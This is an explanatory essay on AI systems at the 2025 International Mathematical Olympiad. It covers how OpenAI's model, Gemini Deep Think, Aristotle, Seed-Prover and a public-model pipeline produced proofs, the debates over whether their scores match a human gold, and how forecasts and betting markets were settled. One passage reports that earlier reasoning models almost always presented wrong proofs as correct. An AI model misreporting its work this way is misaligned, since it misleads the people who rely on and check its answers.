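OpenAI has disclosed little about the training. Rewarding the model for good proofs was one of the main obstacles, since a program cannot check prose against an answer key. Brown said the team had developed new techniques for such "hard-to-verify tasks", and Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the project depended on "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". These comments suggest that the team used some kind of automatic grader for prose, but it has not described one.

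A commenter in *openai claims imo gold medal*, a LessWrong discussion, doubted that mathematical proofs are a good example of something hard to verify. Wei's stated reason for choosing mathematics was that readers agree about proofs far more than about poems. Proofs are slow to check, but experts rarely disagree for long about whether one is valid. The result therefore shows that OpenAI could train a model on work that takes a lot of effort to mark, but it is weaker evidence about work with no agreed standard.

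The other factor was test-time compute, the computation used while the model works on a problem. Brown said that o1 had thought for seconds and the new model for hours. Hsu recalled that the team lengthened the thinking time towards the end of the project and then had to wait a long time for results on its own test problems. When Wei marked them, the improvement made Hsu think gold might be within reach. The system also ran computations in parallel, with what Brown called "a multi-agent component", but he gave no details.

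Brown described the model as a general reasoning model, not one built for the IMO. He had previously spent years on single-purpose systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy, but this time the team wanted techniques that OpenAI could reuse. He said, however, that the preparation had included collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data.

### Gemini Deep Think

Google DeepMind disclosed more about its preparation. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers, which they call parallel thinking. For the olympiad version, the company added reinforcement learning on proofs and other problems that need many steps. It also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included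 general hints on how to approach the IMO in its instructions.

It is hard to judge how much this specialised the model because the company did not publish the hints or the size of the collection. Thang Luong, who led the technical work, told Axios (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025) that the model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model". Human contestants also prepare with years of practice problems and a coach's advice.

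The IMO's coordinators marked Deep Think's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the coordinators found most of them easy to follow. The IMO confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct but did not examine the system or how Google DeepMind had run it, so people could still dispute whether the score was comparable to a student's.

### Two systems that wrote Lean

Harmonic's and ByteDance's systems were more like AlphaProof. People translated the problem statements, and a program checked every step of the proofs. Both companies also used a separate engine for geometry, as Google DeepMind had in 2024. The largest change since AlphaProof was the amount of ordinary mathematical reasoning that went into the formal proofs.

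Harmonic's team describes its system in *Aristotle* (2025). Like AlphaProof, it searches for one line of Lean after another, but it uses a model with more than 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion. Around this search runs a second process:

1. A language model writes a proof in prose.
2. It splits the proof into lemmas, small intermediate results that each need only a short proof.
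3. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects the errors that Lean reports.
4. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model keeps the lemmas that worked and proposes new ones.

Between attempts, Harmonic could also retrain the model on its own searches, much as AlphaProof had practised on variations of a problem.

A prose draft can be useful even if it contains an error. In Problem 4, each number in a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. One of Aristotle's drafts confused a sequence that falls at some point with one that falls at every step. A human marker could easily miss this error because the draft used "decreasing" for both. The argument would not pass Lean's checks in that form, and Aristotle filled the gap while keeping the draft's main ideas.

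In July 2025, Joseph Myers asked on the Lean forum whether Harmonic's system received the answers along with the questions. *Aristotle* reports that a language model with programming tools generated the system's candidate answers. Seed-Prover's candidate answers also came from a language model.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a model writes an entire Lean proof, reads the error messages and tries again, up to 8 to 16 times per attempt. For the hardest problems, the system first generates about 5,000 conjectures that aren't tied to any proof plan. It tries to prove or disprove each one, and after a few days it has thousands of proved facts, from which it picks a few hundred to use in the main proof. For a problem about an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice. This was the first step of the short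 human proof of problem 6 in 2024, which AlphaProof had solved by laboriously working through cases.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover had complete solutions to four problems by the IMO's 18 July deadline, a silver-level result. Once people had translated problem 2, ByteDance's geometry engine solved it in two seconds. Problem 5 needed Seed-Prover's medium setting, and problems 1, 3 and 4 needed the slowest one. The proof of problem 1 came after the deadline. *Aristotle* credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, which is right only if the late proof counts.

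Seed-Prover was also better at combinatorics than AlphaProof had been, although the two teams used different sets of old problems. It solved 7 of 14 combinatorics problems from past IMOs, while AlphaProof had solved about a fifth of a larger set.

### Five solutions from a public model

Balunovic and colleagues had just found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points on the 2025 IMO, even when it picked the best of 32 attempts at each problem. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) obtained complete solutions to problems 1 to 5 from the same model without training it further.

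They had noticed that the model kept running out of room. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per answer, and proving even a trivial fact might take a few thousand. First drafts almost always used up the whole allowance and were mostly poor. Huang and Yang therefore divided the work into separate calls to the model, each with a new allowance:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to present a partial proof rather than a guess.
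2. It reviews and improves the draft.
3. In the role of an IMO marker, it lists every false step and every gap in the argument, but may not repair them.
4. It revises the solution using this list, and the checking starts again.

The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks. If each check had a 20% chance of missing a fatal error and the checks were independent, all five would miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But the same model does all the checking, so it is likely to miss some errors repeatedly, and the true probability must be higher.

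Choosing the best of 32 proofs cannot help if all 32 are wrong. But a wrong proof with one bad step may be close to a right one, and the model can use the list of errors to see what to fix.

At first, Huang and Yang gave the pipeline hints to use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. They argued that any thorough system would try such standard methods anyway. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and still obtained both solutions, but with more computation. The pipeline also solved the same five problems with Grok 4 and with GPT-5. Huang and Yang give its accuracy as about 85.7%, though five full solutions out of six is 83.3%.

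Huang and Yang published their code before the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, so they could not have tuned it to the contest's problems. When the MathArena team ran the code on those problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. The low scores of public models in July therefore reflected how people ran them as well as what the models could do.

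### Problem 3, by a person and by the models

Problem 3 was the hardest one that any of the systems solved. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, such that for all a and b

$$f(a)\ \text{ divides }\ b^{a}-f(b)^{f(a)}$$

The task is to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) ≤ cn always holds. The answer is 4. Chen's proof, in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025), goes roughly as follows.

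1. **f(n) divides nⁿ.** Set both a and b to n. Then f(n) divides the difference of two terms, and it obviously divides the second, so it divides the first, which is nⁿ. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.
2. **If q is a prime with f(q) > 1, then q divides n − f(n) for every n.** This follows from setting a = q and b = n, because raising a number to the power q, or to a power of q, does not change its remainder on division by q (Fermat's little theorem). If there were infinitely many such primes, they would all divide n − f(n), which would have to be 0. Then f(n) = n, and c = 1 is enough.
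3. **In every other case, f(p) = 1 for all odd primes p.**
4. **f(n) is then a power of 2.** Suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n. Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, so r does too. But r divides rⁿ, so it cannot divide the number just below it.
5. **f(n) is at most 4n.** Setting a = n and b = 5 shows that f(n) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest one that divides n. For n = 2, for instance, 5² − 1 = 24 is divisible by 8 but not by 16.
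6. **No smaller constant works.** Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4 and 2 for all other even n. This function satisfies the condition, and f(4) is exactly 4 × 4.

Deep Think's proof, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025), has the same structure as Chen's and ends with the same example. In step 5 it uses 3 where Chen uses 5. The only substantial difference is in step 3, where Chen picks a large prime q that does not leave remainder 1 when divided by p, and suggests using Dirichlet's theorem, an advanced result about primes, to show that such a prime exists. He then sets a = p and b = q.

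Deep Think's proof doesn't need that theorem. It takes the list of primes q with f(q) > 1 and calls their product M. Any prime not on the list has f equal to 1, so by step 2 it must be 1 more than a multiple of M. If M is greater than 2, then M − 1 has a prime factor, which can't be on the list because M and M − 1 have no common factor. That prime must therefore be 1 more than a multiple of M, which is impossible because it is smaller than M. For example, if the list were 3 and 5, M would be 15, and 7 would be a prime factor of M − 1 = 14 but not 1 more than a multiple of 15. So the only prime that can be on the list is 2.

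Aristotle and Deep Think both defined the set of primes with f(p) > 1, Aristotle in Lean, and Chen's second step considers the same primes. The idea seems to come naturally to anyone who starts substituting primes, though the paper *Aristotle* presents it as an example of the system inventing a concept that isn't in the problem. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's proof takes the same approach with minor variations. Epoch AI's review of the contest concluded that doing the obvious thing was enough on this problem.

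That review also noted that the exam was unusual. Chen rated the difficulty of the first five problems at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

However, the ratings reflect difficulty for people, and the AI systems had surprising trouble with the easiest problem. Problem 1 asks about covering a triangle of dots with n lines. When n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line and its dots leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3. Chen explains this reduction in one sentence, while Deep Think and OpenAI's model both used paragraphs of algebra. Seed-Prover finished Problem 1 too late. Epoch AI suspects that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes the reduction easy for people.

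### What happened on problem 6

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles may have different sizes but must not overlap.

One simple attempt leaves the diagonal uncovered. Each row then needs one tile to the left of its gap and one to the right, except that the first and last rows need only one each, for a total of 4,048. The correct answer is 2,112. A 4 × 4 grid already shows how to save tiles. The diagonal arrangement needs six, but five are enough (letters mark the tiles and dots the gaps):

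```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Huang and Yang's pipeline gave the answer 4,048 when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its attempted proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the gaps. Tile C in the small grid is a counterexample because it is to the left of the gap in the second row and to the right of the gap in the third.

OpenAI's model used a great deal of computation on problem 6 before returning "No answer". Hsu found this a little disappointing after so much work, but preferable to an invented solution. Brown said mathematicians' main complaint about earlier reasoning models had been convincing wrong answers, which they had to check line by line. The models tested in *Proof or Bluff?* that spring had almost always presented their solutions as correct, so a model that could reject its own failed attempts was a real change.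 Neither OpenAI's model nor Deep Think earned any points on the problem.

Few contestants did better than the models on problem 6. Only 6 of the 630 solved it completely, and only 55 others earned any points on it, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Chen rated its difficulty at 50. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he doubted he could solve it in months, even with a big hint. He thought the models were good at problems that consist of many small steps, while hard combinatorics often requires a leap of insight.

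### Not the gold that many had forecast

Many of the previous year's forecasts, including one of Burnham's, had been about a better AlphaProof. The contest's organisers may have expected something similar. According to Brown, the IMO invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version about two months before the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in prose, and he said nobody had offered it a prose option.

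AlphaProof's successor would have needed faster search, quicker translation into Lean and better combinatorics. A language model starts from the official text, so it needs no translation, and both companies' models finished within the time limit. Estimating how soon someone could make AlphaProof 16 times faster was therefore a reasonable way to forecast gold for a formal system, but nearly irrelevant for a language model. A language model instead needed to reason reliably over several pages without a program to catch its mistakes. Epoch AI considered this reliability the main achievement of 2025, since each model submitted one solution per problem and five of its solutions had no logical gaps.

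The kind of system also affects what a gold-level score implies about AI in general. Lean can reject any number of wrong proofs with very little computation, and few activities outside mathematics and programming have a comparable checker, so a gold from a system like AlphaProof could have left the rest of AI largely unchanged. The systems that wrote proofs in prose, however, came from the same line of models that companies sell for writing and coding, and OpenAI planned to use the new training methods elsewhere.

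But the 2025 exam did not show that language models had become better at mathematics than AlphaProof. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem that Chen rated 40. The hardest problem that Deep Think and OpenAI's model solved in 2025 was rated 25, and the next hardest was rated 50, so their results don't show whether they could have solved a problem rated 40.

Selsam, of the IMO Grand Challenge, came closest to predicting this outcome in 2023, when he expected language models to win as a side effect of getting bigger. He was right about the kind of system, but both companies also deliberately prepared their models for proofs. The Lean systems partly supported his forecast too, because they relied on language models that reason in prose.

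## Whether the 2025 scores were comparable with a human gold medal

OpenAI's model and Google DeepMind's Deep Think each scored 35 points, the same as about 45 students who won gold medals. Mathematicians immediately disagreed about whether a machine's 35 was comparable to a student's. They argued about how the companies had run their systems, who had marked the proofs, and the exam itself, which was unusually easy apart from one problem.

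### What help would do for a human team

Terence Tao, who had said in June that AI systems were not yet good enough for the olympiad, responded on Mastodon by imagining a human team whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give the students days for each problem, or put them in a time machine where months pass during one exam session. He might rewrite the questions in an easier format, allow software and textbooks, let all six students work together, steer them towards good approaches, or hand in only the best of their six solutions. If all six students failed, he could withdraw the team and never mention that it had taken part.

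Tao thought that students who might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some altered conditions. He warned against simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI and people, unless someone other than the competing companies had set the test conditions. He would not comment on self-reported results if the developers had not disclosed their methods before the contest. He said his remarks were not about any single result.

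A reader in *openai claims imo gold medal* objected that most of Tao's list was irrelevant if OpenAI's account was true. The table compares his changes with what the developers have disclosed.

| Change | OpenAI's model and Deep Think | Harmonic's and ByteDance's systems |
|---|---|---|
| More time | No, but with many computations in parallel | Days for some of ByteDance's proofs, no times from Harmonic |
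| Rewritten questions | No | Yes, people translated them into Lean |
| Tools | None for OpenAI's model | Lean and geometry engines |
| Teamwork | Deep Think could combine parallel attempts, and OpenAI's system had a "multi-agent component" | ByteDance's system built up a pool of proved facts |
| Hints | General advice for Deep Think | None reported |
| People choosing the best attempt | None reported | Unnecessary, since Lean rejects wrong proofs |

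The reader was mostly right about the two systems that wrote prose. Tao's list fits the Lean systems better. In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean forum two weeks before the contest, Kevin Buzzard pointed out that a team could try several Lean versions of a question until it found one on which its system made progress. He had suggested an official translation to the organisers but received no reply.

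For the prose systems, the time machine is the most relevant part of Tao's comparison. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for four and a half hours, the copies do 4,500 hours of work in total, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The time limit therefore restricts only elapsed time, and neither company has said how much computation it used.

A common reply to Tao is that 99.99% of high-school students would score close to zero even with this help, as long as it didn't include proof assistants, the internet or very obvious hints. That is plausible, but the United States has about 17 million students in grades 9 to 12, so the remaining 0.01% is about 1,700 people. The AI researcher Nat McAleese estimated that only about 20 of them are good enough for IMO gold. Tao was talking about students like the other 1,680, who are very good but might need help to reach gold. The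 reply shows that the systems were far ahead of ordinary students, but not whether they were comparable with the 20 or the 1,680.

### Entrants who never report a score

The IMO publishes every contestant's marks, even if they are all zero, whereas a company can test its system privately and not report the result. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of a lucky gold and published only successes, the public would have a 65% chance of hearing about at least one gold.

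Companies had a reason to behave this way. In Jiang's discussion, the mathematician Patrick Massot said he had heard from the AlphaProof team that they were not interested in competing, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He acknowledged that this might be a bluff. Google DeepMind never published a 2025 score for AlphaProof, so outsiders can't tell whether it took the exam.

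Luck is still a poor explanation for the results in July. Five teams reported solving the same five problems, using at least three kinds of system. Lucky systems would have failed on different problems. Hidden failures also matter less to a forecaster who wants to know whether any AI system can reach gold than to someone deciding which company's model is most reliable.

### Ten attempts, one submission

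Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explained in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that models often use best-of-n, which means producing several solutions and submitting the one they rate highest. She compared this to several students working separately and then meeting to pick the best solution. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed contestants to do this.

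Scores could rise a lot if a solver made many attempts at each problem and submitted the best one. A solver with a 30% chance of solving a problem has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of failing all ten of ten independent attempts. With a perfect judge to pick out a correct attempt, the solver would therefore succeed 97% of the time. The chance of solving five such problems would rise from 0.2% to 87%.

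Much of that gain depends on having a perfect judge. If the solver has to choose for itself and can't distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones, its success rate is still 30%. Suppose instead that it accepts 90% of its correct proofs and 20% of its wrong ones, then submits one of the accepted proofs at random. Each attempt produces an accepted correct proof with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and an accepted wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the submitted proof is correct about 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 66% of the time.

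| Who chooses among ten attempts | One problem | All of five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 30% | 0.2% |
| The solver, accepting 20% of wrong proofs | 66% | 12% |
| The solver, accepting 2% of wrong proofs | 92% | 65% |
| A perfect judge | 97% | 87% |

More attempts would not help the solver in the second row, because even after a thousand, a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. To improve, it has to recognise errors more reliably, which is a mathematical skill that contestants also need.

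It therefore matters a great deal whether people or the AI system choose which solution to submit. Joseph Myers set out a fair procedure in Jiang's discussion before the contest. An AI system could make many attempts, but it would have to decide for itself which to submit, without people picking the best of 100, and the submission could be no longer than a human's. OpenAI's model and Deep Think each submitted one solution per problem. If they chose the solutions themselves, selecting from many attempts does not make their scores invalid.

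Running parallel copies of a model makes the amount of work unequal, because no contestant can sit ten separate nine-hour exams on the same six problems. That is a good reason not to call the model and the student equally talented. It matters less to someone asking what a company can do with AI, since the company can run parallel copies outside an exam too.

### What the IMO certified

In a statement for the closing day, 19 July, IMO president Gregor Dolinar called AI's progress exciting but said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computation the companies had used, whether people had been involved, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He did say that correct proofs are valid, whoever or whatever produces them.

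Two days later, he confirmed that Google DeepMind had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score". The two statements are compatible because coordinators can judge a proof complete without knowing how many machines worked on it or what instructions they had. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, went further, writing that Deep Think ran under the IMO's supervision. That is hard to reconcile with Dolinar's statement that the IMO could not rule out human involvement.

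Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who helped to set and mark that year's problems, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators for their opinion is not the same as sending solutions through channels that the contest's leading officials have endorsed. The marker also recalled employees of an unnamed AI company approaching coordinators with laptops at the closing dinner and asking them to mark solutions on the spot.

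Normal marking involves much more discussion. Evan Chen, a coordinator for problem 3 that year, describes it in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). Coordinators solve the problem before writing the marking scheme, then read about 100 scripts each. He repeats the joke that leaders are defence attorneys and coordinators are prosecutors. The scheme for problem 3 was so harsh that he had to call over the problem's captain several times to assure a leader that "it's really this strict".

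OpenAI's proofs did not go through any of this. Myers did not think that any of the 91 coordinators had assessed them. The three former medallists who marked each proof worked for OpenAI, and they could not have used the official marking schemes, which are confidential. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind raised the same objection, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. The objection was serious because losing one point would have left the model with 34, a silver-level score.

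Marking schemes mostly decide how much an incomplete solution is worth. A complete and correct proof gets 7 points under any of them, and OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check. Davis and Marcus were scathing about the company's publicity but accepted all five solutions as correct, though they found three of them much worse than Deep Think's. On problem 2, Deep Think gave a classical geometric argument, while OpenAI's model turned the diagram into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. Davis and Marcus did not think the model should lose points for this, since IMO markers accept untidy work from students.

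OpenAI's 35 was therefore probably a gold-level score, although official graders did not mark it. The evidence that the proofs were correct is stronger for Deep Think, but for both systems the public has only the company's own account of the test conditions.

### When to announce

*IMO 2025* reports that OpenAI published its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. OpenAI and the olympiad community have disagreed about whether the company should have waited.

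- **OpenAI.** Noam Brown said that he had spoken to an IMO board member before the announcement, who asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony. It did so. He said that nobody had asked for a longer delay.
- **Google DeepMind.** Hassabis said the board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Luong told Axios that the company had held back over the weekend out of respect for the students. It announced on Monday 21 July, after getting permission.
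- **Harmonic.** The company said the board had asked participating companies to wait until 28 July. Mikhail Samin, who had bet on an early AI gold, wrote that these companies had agreed on the date at a meeting on 16 July.
- **Myers.** He talked to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. With her approval, he reported a general sense among the Jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce so early. The coordinators wanted companies to wait at least a week after the ceremony.

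These accounts can all be true. OpenAI had not arranged for the IMO to test its model, so it was probably not at the meeting where the other companies heard about the 28 July date. The one person OpenAI asked may have mentioned only the ceremony. Samin at first repeated a friend's claim that OpenAI had announced its result before the ceremony, but the marker's account and Brown's both contradict this.

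OpenAI could have found out what the coordinators wanted by asking more people, but it had a commercial reason not to. Its announcement also put pressure on other companies. The marker complained that competitors had since rushed to publish, and even Google DeepMind announced its result a week before the date Harmonic gave. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but it worsened the problem Tao raised, because a company outside the IMO's arrangements sets its own conditions and reports on them itself.

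Some newspapers led with the students' results. Free Malaysia Today's headline, *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), was accurate, since five contestants got full marks.

### Five accessible problems and a brutal one

Writing for Epoch AI in August, Greg Burnham argued that the exam had given AI systems very little chance to show a new ability, because the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any a system had solved. His objection would apply even if both companies had followed all the contestants' rules.

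| Problem | Area | MOHS rating | What AI had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | No public model solved it |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of old IMO geometry problems |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Gemini 2.5 Pro earned substantial partial credit |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Gemini 2.5 Pro earned substantial partial credit |
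| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No language model found even the answer |

The USAMO problem that Deep Think solved in May was rated 30, higher than any of the five. The 2025 exam had nothing rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show how much harder a problem the new models could solve. Burnham's favourite test in that range is a problem rated 35 that AlphaProof failed to solve. The public version of Deep Think got it wrong all six times he tried it, though a different version took the olympiad.

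Chen also found problem 3 easier than usual. He woke at five one morning, jet-lagged, and had a full solution by six, although he normally considers himself lucky to solve a problem 3 or 6 within four and a half hours. He knew the medal cutoffs would be high. He thought comparing medals between people and computers was "more distracting than helpful", and advised his readers to try the problems instead.

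Burnham's claim that he learned little from the result is open to challenge, because he had given a language model at most a 5% chance of solving problem 3 or 6.

Burnham's 5% forecast scored badly mostly because the exam had an unusually easy problem 3. A reader in *openai claims imo gold medal* calculated from past ratings that a problem 3 this easy had about an 8% chance of appearing. Burnham's forecast then implies that he gave a language model at most a 0.05/0.08 = 63% chance of solving such an easy one. Of the 4.3 bits that his forecast lost, 3.6 came from the unlikely exam and only about 0.7 from the model's performance on it. The split is rough, since he may have assumed a figure other than 8%, but it supports his claim that he had little reason to change his view of AI's abilities.

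His argument is weaker where it relies on human ratings. People found problem 1 the easiest, but the experimental models solved it when no public model had. Huang and Yang's pipeline later solved it with a public model, which weakens this counterexample.

Burnham thought the result was informative about reliability. A model with a 60% chance of solving each of the five easier problems would solve all five only 8% of the time, while a model with a 95% chance on each would do so 77% of the time. If two models' results are independent, both are about 100 times as likely to solve all five at 95% as at 60%. The ratio should be smaller in practice, since both models took the same exam and the companies could have kept quiet about a failure. Burnham thought such reliability could matter outside mathematics, in fields where experts recognise good work but no program can check it.

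The students faced the same gap in difficulty, and a contestant who scored 35 in 2025 had not shown an ability to solve problems rated 30 to 45 either. The gap therefore does not make the AI scores less comparable with that year's medals, although it makes both poor measures of who could handle a harder exam.

### From olympiad problems to research

Buzzard was more concerned with what people would infer from the score than with the score itself. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, he wrote in Jiang's discussion that he had arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal and "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". An expert stuck on a research problem often knows that no existing technique is strong enough, and a machine trained on everything people have written might be no better able to solve it. He had no opinion on whether AI would eventually be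 able to help with research, but called it an important open question and said there was no evidence of it yet.

Andy Jiang, who had started the discussion, thought a gold medallist could still be useful if one were on call day and night and did not mind wasting their time. Researchers sometimes need to settle a small test case that is about as hard as an olympiad problem. Myers replied that such a question is rarely fully formulated at the start. The researcher may not know exactly which statement to prove, and keeps adjusting it until it is both provable and useful for the larger argument.

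The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Davis and Marcus dismissed a prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year as pure fantasy, and said AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, in 1996. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said she would not be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the next year.

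Hsu's expectation proved more accurate. AI had already made small contributions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes four mathematicians who tried the system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and slightly improved the best known results on 23. Larger results followed. The Washington Post reported that a general OpenAI model, with no special tuning for mathematics, had solved an eighty-year-old problem for which Paul Erdős had offered a prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

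On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's remark, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He wrote its 17 million lines of Lean with Claude, Anthropic's model. Lean users confirmed the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria for judging such proofs that Buzzard had published that month.

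These results answer Buzzard's open question, but they don't show that a gold-level score was enough for research. The 2026 systems were newer than those that took the 2025 exam, and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. Buzzard's comparison with his younger self was fair, since he too needed further training between his medal and his first useful theorem. His training took years, while AI went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in less than a year and a half.

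## How the bets, markets and forecasting questions were settled

Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI said their models had won gold medals. Manifold traders who had bet on an AI gold by the end of 2025 won, but a Polymarket contract whose first sentence described the same event ended up trading at a tenth of a cent. Hardly anyone disputed that the proofs were correct. The questions were settled differently because their resolution criteria differed, often in a single clause.

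### The wager

Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of gold and Christiano 8%, but under two different wordings. The creator of the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* avoided choosing between the wordings by having the market resolve yes "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge that an AI has succeeded at this task". He planned to let the two men confer first, but one man's acknowledgement would be enough even if the other disagreed. Yudkowsky wrote on the market's page that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up.

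Before the contest, Christiano listed on the same page what would make him concede. The table applies his main conditions to the five teams that reported solving five problems.

| Christiano's condition | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Harmonic, ByteDance, and Huang and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold, with no partial credit | Five, and gold needed five | Five each, but one of ByteDance's came late |
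| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes | ByteDance took days on some problems, and the others gave no times |
| No changes to the system after seeing the exam | No sign of any | Huang and Yang at first gave hints for two problems |

The argument about who had marked OpenAI's proofs made no difference here, because Christiano had expected companies to mark their own work and was willing to accept any conclusion that looked defensible.

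Christiano was stricter about time. If a developer gave no running times and the system seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would ask for them, and if he got no answer, he would assume that the system had exceeded the time limit. He also had a rule for incomplete reports. If a system solved problem 4 instantly and problem 5 in three hours, but nobody reported its time on problem 6, he would assume that it had split the remaining four and a half hours equally between problems 5 and 6. The solution to problem 5 would then not count, because it took longer than the two and a quarter hours allotted to it.

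Without the two systems that met the time limit, the wager could therefore have depended on Harmonic's unpublished running times.

The Manifold price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Christiano's 2022 post thought the result did not quite count yet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market later resolved yes, "with Paul confirming", according to the thread. Traders had argued for months about whether the deadline was the July contest or the end of the year, but a system that took the exam in July met both deadlines.

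Some stored copies of the Manifold market's page carry the label "Resolved N/A", meaning cancelled, and the date 9 December. The label probably refers to a parallel sweepstakes version, in which traders could win cash, and the year is probably 2024. When a trader asked why the sweepstakes market had closed, someone replied on the page that the criteria were not good enough and that it "was sweepified in haste". A copy with the label also contains trades and arguments from early 2025, so the main market was still running then.

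### The hardest problem

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and none did. Under his rule, the hardest problem was problem 3 in 2024 and problem 6 in 2025, and no AI system solved either. The rule's two exceptions did not apply in 2025 because both require problem 6 to be geometry or algebra, and it was combinatorics.

In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the outcome of the wager "not super clear cut" because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. That is generous to Christiano, who had given separate forecasts for gold and for the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gains one bit for gold, but Christiano gets no credit for his 4% forecast on the hardest problem because Yudkowsky never gave a number to compare it with.

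Together, the results settle an argument among the commenters. One thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem", as the rule defined it, than to win gold, and offered to bet on it. The 2016 silver medallist argued that gold was more likely, and used the 2015 exam to show how a machine could score 35 without solving problem 6. Two systems did this on the 2025 exam, although they were language models and he had imagined specialised solvers.

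Christiano had already explained on the market's page why his number was low. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and had kept his final figure low partly to stay consistent with his first guess. He also pointed to adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the claim he disagreed with most, which was likely to be one of Christiano's worst. But Christiano didn't think these biases were the main cause, because progress in mathematics had been much faster than he expected.

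### Polymarket's two sources

Traders exchanged about $1 million on Polymarket's 2025 market. In the last trades that Struct lists, buyers paid 99.9 cents for a No share and 0.1 cents for a Yes share. Each share was worth $1 if correct.

The rules first said that the contract would pay if "any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad". They then named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as resolution sources, and said the contract would resolve to yes if "either source demonstrates that an AI has won the challenge/prize".

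Read literally, the second passage gives one way to reach Yes without excluding others, so a holder of Yes could have argued that OpenAI's 35 points satisfied the first sentence. But the first sentence is also problematic, because the IMO gives medals only to students. The final price shows that traders expected the two named sources to decide the outcome, and neither the inactive Grand Challenge nor the AIMO Prize had a winner to announce.

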